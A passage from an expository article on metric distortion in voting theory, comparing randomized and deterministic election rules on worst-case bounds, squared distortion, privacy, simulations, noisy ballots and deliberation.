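so the distortion is at most 7/3. These bounds allow b a ratio of 3 only if all of o's cost comes from b's supporters, and a a ratio of 5 only if none of it does. For general r, electing b with probability r/(1 − r + r²) gives

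$$\text{distortion}\ \le\ 3-\frac{2r^2}{1-r+r^2}$$

In the library election, site b has r = 2/5 and the modified veto selects site a. The lottery elects b with probability 0.53 and a with probability 0.47. The formula guarantees a distortion of at most 2.58, and the six-metric test shows that the distortion on these ballots is 1.95.

If no candidate has more than 10 percent of the first choices, the formula gives 2.978 at best. For the general theorem, Seddighin and Seddighin replace the popular candidate with a group of candidates whose supporters nearly all rank the group above everyone outside a small buffer. If no two-candidate lottery beat 3 by the required amount, there would be such a group with between 5 and 75 percent of the first choices. The same assumption would then produce another group whose share is smaller by at least 1/4,000 of the electorate but still at least 5 percent.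 Repeating this step 3,000 times would bring the share down to zero, which contradicts the 5 percent minimum.

Each step requires a far smaller margin of error than the next, so the proven improvement on 3 is so small that we would have to take the logarithm of its reciprocal more than 4,000 times to get down to 1. The theorem shows that two candidates are enough to beat 3, but leaves open whether they can beat it by a useful amount.

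### Why two candidates cannot guarantee less than 7/3

*Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets* (Peters, 2026) connects short lists to undominated sets. A set of candidates is γ-undominated if, for each candidate outside it, at most a fraction γ of the voters prefer that candidate to every member of the set.

Suppose a fraction γ of the voters prefer a candidate c to every candidate the lottery can elect. Suppose also that each voter is one unit from c and from the candidates she ranks above c, and three units from those she ranks below c. The average distance from the voters to c is then 1. Whoever wins is three units from the voters in that fraction and at least one unit from the others, so the lottery's distortion is at least 3γ + (1 − γ) = 1 + 2γ.

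In some elections, every pair of candidates has a rival whom nearly two thirds of the voters prefer to both. One such election has three large groups of candidates, X, Y and Z. A third of the voters rank the groups in the order XYZ, a third YZX and a third ZXY. The candidates in each group are also arranged in a circle. Within each third of the voters, the rankings of a group's candidates are the rotations of that circular order, all equally common. So for any candidate, nearly all voters prefer the one before it in the circle.

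- If both members of the pair are in X, two thirds of the voters prefer any candidate in Z to both.
- If one is in X and the other in Y, two thirds rank X above Y. Nearly all of these voters prefer the predecessor of the pair's member in X to both.

The other cases follow by symmetry. As γ approaches 2/3, the lower bound on the distortion approaches 1 + 4/3 = 7/3. *A few good choices* (2025) shows more generally that, for sets of size K, γ cannot always be below 2/(K + 1). This implies a lower bound of 1 + 4/(K + 1) for lotteries over K candidates. For K ≥ 3, this bound is at most 2, which is weaker than the general lower bound of 2.1126.

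Whether 7/3 is achievable also matters for undominated pairs. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) proved that every election has a pair with γ of about 0.81, and *A few good choices* lowered this to 0.75. A two-candidate lottery with a guarantee below 2.5 would lower γ further.

### When one ballot should barely matter

When a lottery draws from a list of K equally likely entries, its probabilities change in steps of at least 1/K, however many people vote, so a lottery with a short list can change abruptly. Sakaue and colleagues instead studied the requirement that one voter should have little effect on the lottery, using two measures.

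Sensitivity concerns a voter who stays away. Let σ be the full set of rankings and σ⁻ᵛ the rankings without voter v. The sensitivity of a rule f is the largest possible value of

$$\frac{W_d\big(f(\sigma),f(\sigma^{-v})\big)}{\min_c\text{cost}_d(c)}$$

where costs are averages over the voters. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability that turns one lottery into the other. Moving a probability of 0.1 to a site 4 km away, for example, counts as 0.4 km.

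Differential privacy concerns a voter who changes her ballot, when the public learns only the winner. A rule is (θ, δ)-private if, for any two sets of rankings σ and τ that differ in one ballot and any set S of candidates,

$$\Pr_\sigma[\text{winner in }S]\ \le\ e^{\theta}\,\Pr_\tau[\text{winner in }S]+\delta$$

When θ and δ are close to 0, the winner's name reveals almost nothing about any one ballot.

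| Rule | Distortion | Sensitivity | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic rule with finite distortion | 3 or more | at least 1 | none |
| Random dictatorship | 3 − 2/n | at least 1 | θ = 0, δ = 1/n |
| Kempe's rule | 3 − 2/m | above 1/2 | θ = 0, δ = 9/n |
| Rule of Sakaue and colleagues | below 3 by a constant | of order (log m + 1)/n | θ of order (log m + log(1/δ) + 1)/n |

Deterministic rules fail because, if the voters switch from a to b one at a time, a single ballot must change the winner. Under random dictatorship, one ballot changes each candidate's probability of winning by at most 1/n, but even that can be large compared with the optimal cost. Suppose n − 1 voters are at a and one is at b, one unit away. Removing the voter at b shifts a probability of 1/n from b to a, across one unit of distance. The average cost of a is also 1/n, so the ratio of the shift to the optimal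 cost is 1.

Sakaue and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing the list at random too. Their rule selects each of the mᴷ ordered lists L of K entries with probability proportional to exp(−ηλ(L)), where 1 + 2λ(L) is the list's distortion, and then draws the winner from the selected list. Lists with low distortion are more likely, but a small change in λ changes a list's probability only slightly. One voter changes λ by an amount of order 1/n when λ is low, partly because each listed candidate has a probability of at least 1/K. The factor log m arises because a single good list may have to outweigh nearly mᴷ bad ones, which requires η to be of order K log m.

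No rule with finite distortion can have sensitivity below 1/(2n), so the result is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. But the proven distortion bound is only about 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ below 3, because the rule uses the billion-entry lists of Cai and colleagues. With those constants, the privacy theorem applies only to elections with more than 10¹⁹ voters.

The theorems of Sakaue and colleagues hold for any list length, so the shorter lists of Jia and Peng improve these figures considerably. With 2,099 entries, the distortion falls to about 2.74. But for ten candidates, the proven bound on θ reaches 1 only when there are nearly 8 billion voters, and the rule would have to score 10²⁰⁹⁹ lists.

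## Does the advantage hold for single outcomes and typical elections?

A lottery's distortion is an average over the draw, but each election has only one draw. It is also a worst case over ballots and metrics, and ordinary elections may be very different from that case. For both reasons, the improvement from 3 to 2.1248 could be less valuable in practice.

### The spread behind the average

In the earlier worst case for random dictatorship with 100 voters, the expected total distance is 2.98 times the minimum, but no single draw gives a ratio near 2.98. The rule elects a, the best candidate, with probability 99%. With probability 1%, it elects b, who has one supporter and a total distance 199 times the minimum. The standard deviation of the ratio is 19.7, more than six times its mean.

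*Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2018) measures this risk by squared distortion, the worst-case expected square of the cost ratio. Random dictatorship has no finite guarantee for squared costs, as shown earlier. In this example, the expected square is 397. A rule with squared distortion S has distortion at most √S, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares.

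The 2-Agree rule of Gross and colleagues draws voters until two name the same favourite, and it is much safer in this example. With two candidates it needs at most three draws, and b wins only if at least two of three randomly drawn voters support b. This is possible because the rule can draw the same voter twice, and it happens in about one in 3,400 elections.

| Rule | Chance that b wins | Expected ratio | Expected squared ratio |
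|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 1% | 2.98 | 397 |
| 2-Agree | 0.03% | 1.06 | 12.8 |
| Plurality Veto | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 2-Agree rule also gives voters little incentive to misreport their rankings. Gross and colleagues show that, with at least 50 voters and three to eight candidates, an honest voter's expected distance from the winner is at most about 5 percent more than she could achieve by misreporting.

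But its protection against bad outcomes fails when there are many candidates. Suppose 100 voters each name a different favourite. Some candidate then wins with probability at least 1/100. The opponent can put that candidate and its one supporter one unit away from everyone else, and put all the other voters and candidates at almost the same point. That candidate's total distance to the voters is 99 times the minimum, so the expected squared ratio is at least 99. Fain and colleagues prove that squared distortion grows in proportion to the number of candidates for any rule that uses only a fixed number of each voter's top choices, even if it collects them from every voter.

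### A random referee

One comparison between two candidates is enough to remove this problem. The random referee rule of Fain and colleagues draws three voters independently. The first two name their favourites, and the third, the referee, chooses between them. In the last example, the outlier wins only if the outlying voter fills at least two of the three roles.

With two candidates, this rule is equivalent to 2-Agree, since both elect whichever candidate at least two of three random voters support. With more candidates, the referee's preference between the two proposals gives information that first choices don't.

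The proof shows that two voters near the best candidate o are enough for a good result. Let u and v be the voters who make proposals, w the referee, and Z the distance from a voter to o. Each proposal is at most twice as far from o as the voter who makes it, so the winner is at most 2 max(Zᵤ, Zᵥ) from o. Now suppose that u is closer to o than v, but the referee picks v's proposal. The referee is then no farther from that proposal than from u's, so

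$$d(o,\text{winner})\ \le\ Z_w+d(w,\text{top}(u))\ \le\ 2Z_w+d(o,\text{top}(u))\ \le\ 2\,(Z_w+Z_u)$$

If the referee picks u's proposal, the winner is even closer. Write α for the smaller of max(Zᵤ, Zᵥ) and Z_w + min(Zᵤ, Zᵥ). The winner's average distance from the voters is at most μ + 2α, where μ is the average distance to o. Each Z has mean μ, and the three draws are independent. Since α is at most Zᵤ + Zᵥ, its mean is at most 2μ. Since α² is at most the product of the two bounds, its mean is at most that of ZᵤZ_w + ZᵥZ_w + ZᵤZᵥ, which is 3μ². Therefore

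$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu+2\alpha)^2\big]\ \le\ \mu^2+4\mu\cdot 2\mu+4\cdot 3\mu^2\ =\ 21\,\mu^2$$

The squared distortion is at most 21, so the distortion is at most √21, or about 4.58. This bound on the average is worse than random dictatorship's 3, but the risk is much lower. In the plane, when every voter is located at her favourite alternative, the referee also improves the average. The distortion is then below 1.97, while for rules that use only a fixed number of favourites it approaches 2 as the election grows.

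#### More voters, thinner tails

*Concentration of Distortion* (Fain, Fan and Munagala, 2020) extends the idea to more than two proposals. Its method draws k voters, asks each for a favourite, and has the whole electorate choose among these favourites by Copeland's rule. In a large electorate, the chance that the winner's ratio exceeds c is at most (11/c)ᵏ. The chance of a ratio above 55 is therefore at most 0.8 percent with three proposals and 0.03 percent with five. For random dictatorship, the expected ratio of 3 implies only that this chance is at most 3.7 percent.

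A version that needs fewer voters draws 2k − 1 of them at random and holds a vote among only those voters, with their favourites as the candidates. The chance that its ratio exceeds c is at most (17/c)ᵏ. With nine voters (k = 5), the chance of a ratio above 55 is therefore less than 0.3 percent, regardless of the size of the electorate.

The paper also tests these rules on the 2015 participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 945 residents chose among 23 projects with a budget of $600,000. It treats every possible set of projects as a candidate and measures distance by how much two sets overlap. In 1,000 runs of each rule, social cost varied much less under the sampled elections than under random dictatorship, and was also lower on average.

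### What a deterministic rule offers

Plurality Veto and Plurality Matching need no tail bound, because their winner's total distance from the voters is never more than three times the minimum, so their squared distortion is at most 9. In 2018, the natural deterministic comparison was Copeland's rule, and the random referee's squared distortion of 21 improved on Copeland's 5² = 25. It doesn't improve on the 9 of the two newer rules, but the referee rule still needs answers from only three people.

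Bounds for maximal lotteries have improved too. Cai and colleagues proved that every candidate a maximal lottery can elect has a ratio of at most H = 4 + √17 (see the previous section). A ratio X between 1 and H satisfies (X − 1)(X − H) ≤ 0, so X² ≤ (H + 1)X − H. Since the expected ratio is at most 3, the expected square of the ratio is at most 3(H + 1) − H = 2H + 3, or about 19.2.

| Rule | Expected ratio at most | Expected squared ratio at most | Worst possible winner's ratio at most |
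|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality Veto | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Maximal lottery | 3 | 19.2 | 8.12 |
| Random referee | 4.58 | 21 | no constant limit |
| Random dictatorship | 3 | no constant limit | no constant limit |

If only the worst possible winner matters, lotteries cannot beat deterministic rules, because in the tied election any candidate with a chance of winning may have three times the minimum total distance from the voters.

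For squared costs, a lottery can still help. In the tied election, a fair coin gives an expected squared ratio of (1 + 9)/2 = 5, while a deterministic choice can give 9. No other lottery does better there. A lottery can also help when one of many candidates has half of the first choices. If Seddighin and Seddighin's two-candidate lottery picks that candidate with probability 3/4, its bounds give an expected squared ratio of at most 7. These results leave open whether some lottery stays below 9 in every election.

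A deterministic rule needs more information from voters than a lottery does to achieve low distortion. Kempe lists three desirable properties of a rule: low distortion, little communication and no randomness. Known rules achieve any two of them. Random dictatorship uses randomness, Copeland's rule requires a lot of communication, and plurality has high distortion.

Running a deterministic rule on a random sample of voters is a compromise. Anagnostides and colleagues need a sample of order m/ε² for a ratio of 3 + ε, where m is the number of candidates, but only log(m)/ε² for a ratio of 5 + ε. Both bounds hold with 99 percent probability, so they limit the ratio in a single election rather than on average, but they do not cover the other 1 percent.

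### How lotteries do on ordinary ballots

The second objection concerns the ballots. Frank and Lederer generated 840,000 elections with 5, 10 or 15 candidates and 11 to 201 voters, and calculated the distortion of five randomized rules on each one. Their 14 ways of generating ballots belong to four groups:

- Impartial culture gives every voter an independent, completely random ranking.
- Euclidean models put voters and candidates at random points in a cube or ball, with 1 to 15 dimensions.
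- Mallows models start from one common ranking and add random deviations.
- Urn models make a ranking more likely once an earlier voter has used it, which produces large blocs.

These figures are averages over ballots, but not over metrics. Even when the rankings were generated from points in a cube, the calculation discards the points' positions and uses whichever metric fits the ballots and gives the highest cost ratio. The ratio under the original distances could be much lower.

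#### Calculating the worst metric

A direct linear program would include a triangle inequality for every triple of points. With 201 voters and 15 candidates, that is on the order of 10 million constraints. Frank and Lederer instead use the biased metrics introduced earlier, in which ρ(x) is the distance from the best candidate o to candidate x. For a lottery p, they

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_x p(x)\sum_v d(v,x)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \rho(o)=0,\quad \rho(x)\ge 0,\quad \sum_v d(v,o)=1\\ & 2\,d(v,o)\ge \rho(x)-\rho(y)\quad\text{whenever } x\succeq_v y\\ & d(v,x)\le d(v,o)+\rho(y)\quad\text{whenever } x\succeq_v y\\ & d(v,x)+d(v,o)\ge\rho(x)\end{aligned}$$

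The maximum and minimum in the formulas for a biased metric become separate linear inequalities. As in Pulyassary and Swamy's method, the largest answer over all o is the lottery's exact distortion on those ballots. There are now on the order of nm² constraints, or about 45,000 for the same election, and the calculation takes about 20 seconds on one processor core.

#### The averages

Most averages are between 2 and 2.5.

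| Rule | Worst-case guarantee | Average distortion in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery mixed with RaDiUS | 2.753 | 2 to 2.15 in nearly every model |
| Random choice among possible Plurality Veto winners | 3 | In a three-dimensional cube, mostly below 2 with 5 candidates but above 2.2 with 15 |
| Maximal lottery | 3 | About 2.25 for impartial culture with 5 candidates, lower in more structured models |
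| Lottery based only on who wins each pairwise vote | 4 | Almost the same as the maximal lottery |
| Random dictatorship | 3 | Near 2 for impartial culture with many voters, but often clearly the worst in structured models |

The worst-case guarantees predict these averages poorly. Of the last two rules, random dictatorship has the better guarantee (3 rather than 4) but usually does worse, because it rarely elects a compromise candidate whom few voters rank first.

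However, worst cases are not always rare. In the urn models, especially the one with the largest blocs, every rule came close to its worst-case bound in at least one simulated election. For example, if the blocs have different favourites but agree on their second choice, the ballots resemble a bad case for random dictatorship.

Frank and Lederer also used real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. In each election, the voters are countries, the candidates are songs, and the rankings come from Spotify's most-played lists for one day in 2017. An election typically had 40 to 50 countries and about 20 songs. The results resembled those of the structured models, and random dictatorship often had much higher distortion than the other rules. In elections from the first three months of the year, one song was often so dominant that every rule except random dictatorship had very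 low distortion.

#### The missing deterministic rules

All five rules in the simulations are randomized, so the averages don't measure the gap to deterministic rules such as Plurality Veto or Copeland's rule. One model allows an indirect comparison, because on a line with an odd number of voters the maximal lottery always elects the Condorcet winner and so acts as a deterministic rule. With five candidates, its average was surprisingly high and its worst results were close to 3, because the Condorcet winner often beats a neighbour only narrowly. The random choice among possible Plurality Veto winners did best on the line, since it spreads the probability over several candidates near the middle.

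For impartial culture, a theorem gives the gap exactly. With many voters, all rankings become almost equally common, so half of the voters prefer any candidate to any other and a fraction 1/m ranks each candidate first. If the best candidate o wins with probability p(o), the cost ratio in the simple metric for o is

$$1+\frac{1-p(o)}{1-\frac1m}\ =\ 2+\frac{1}{m-1}-\frac{m}{m-1}\,p(o)$$

The opponent chooses the candidate with the smallest probability as o. A deterministic rule gives some candidate probability 0, so its distortion is 2 + 1/(m − 1). Equal probabilities give a distortion of exactly 2, which random dictatorship approaches as the electorate grows. The gap between 2 + 1/(m − 1) and 2 is 0.25 with 5 candidates and 0.07 with 15, whereas the best worst-case guarantees for deterministic and randomized rules differ by at least 0.875.

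So for completely random ballots with many candidates, randomization hardly matters. But such ballots are unrealistic. The theorem doesn't cover the structured models, and we have no direct comparison for them.

### When votes are noisy

Real voters also make mistakes. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) models this by having each voter rank candidates at random, with closer candidates more likely to come first. In one version, a voter picks her first choice with probability proportional to 1/distance², then picks each later choice the same way from the remaining candidates. Distortion then averages over the random ballots as well as the lottery's draw.

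With this kind of noise, Copeland's rule has a distortion of at most 2 in large elections, down from 5 with exact rankings. Random dictatorship's distortion rises from 3 to at least 1 + √(m − 1)/2 with m candidates, which is 6 when m = 101.

Suppose the best of 101 candidates is one unit from every voter and the other 100 share a location ten units from every voter. Each distant candidate has a hundredth of the best one's weight, so their combined weight equals the best one's. Half of the voters therefore rank a distant candidate first, and random dictatorship has an expected ratio of (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. The best candidate gets about 99 percent of the vote against any single distant one, so Copeland's rule elects it.

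Noise can help a deterministic rule because vote shares then reflect how strongly voters feel. In the tied election, half of the voters were at a and the other half were indifferent but all voted for b. If the indifferent voters choose at random instead, a gets about three quarters of the votes, and the rule can choose a without randomizing.

Some deterministic rules, such as Plurality Veto, do not benefit from this noise. Plurality Veto's distortion grows at least in proportion to the cube root of the number of candidates, because the rule relies heavily on first choices. The bound for Copeland's rule depends on the amount of noise. If the weights are 1/distance⁴, so that voters make fewer mistakes, the proven bound is about 3.39.

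Goyal and Sarmasarkar analyze only one lottery, random dictatorship, so their results don't show that deterministic rules are generally better than lotteries. In the example with 101 candidates, a maximal lottery would also elect the best candidate.

### When voters deliberate first

Discussion can reveal the strength of preferences more directly. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) analyzes a method in which many random groups of k voters each discuss two candidates and choose one. Copeland's rule then picks the winner from the results for all pairs.

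In one model of a discussion, each member has a weight equal to the difference between her distances to the two candidates. The group picks each candidate with probability proportional to the total weight of that candidate's supporters. If one member with a weight of 1 supports a and two members with weights of 0.1 each support b, the group picks a with probability 1/1.2, or about 83 percent.

| Group size | Copeland's guarantee | No deterministic rule can guarantee less than | No lottery can guarantee less than |
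|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.35 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 1.51 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.91 | 1.37 | 1.18 |

When voters deliberate in groups of three, a deterministic rule can achieve distortion below 3, and with groups of four it can get below 2.1126, the lower bound for lotteries without deliberation. Lotteries that use the same group decisions may still do better, since their lower bounds are smaller. But as the groups grow, the distortion of Copeland's rule approaches 1, the minimum, so the possible benefit of randomization shrinks to zero.

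In a second model, the group always picks the candidate with the smaller total distance to its members. Copeland's guarantee is then 4.41 for pairs and 2.78 for groups of three, so Copeland does not beat 3 when voters talk only in pairs.

The distortion also depends on what each group is asked. If groups name their favourite among all candidates instead of comparing two, the distortion can be at least 3 for any fixed group size, with or without a lottery. This happens when each group has its own candidate, one unit from its members and three units from all other voters, and a common candidate is just over one unit from every voter. Each group names its own candidate, so none proposes the common one.

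These guarantees depend on people with strong preferences persuading those who are nearly indifferent. Goel and colleagues also consider discussions in which strength of preference matters less, and the bounds for those are closer to the bound for random dictatorship.
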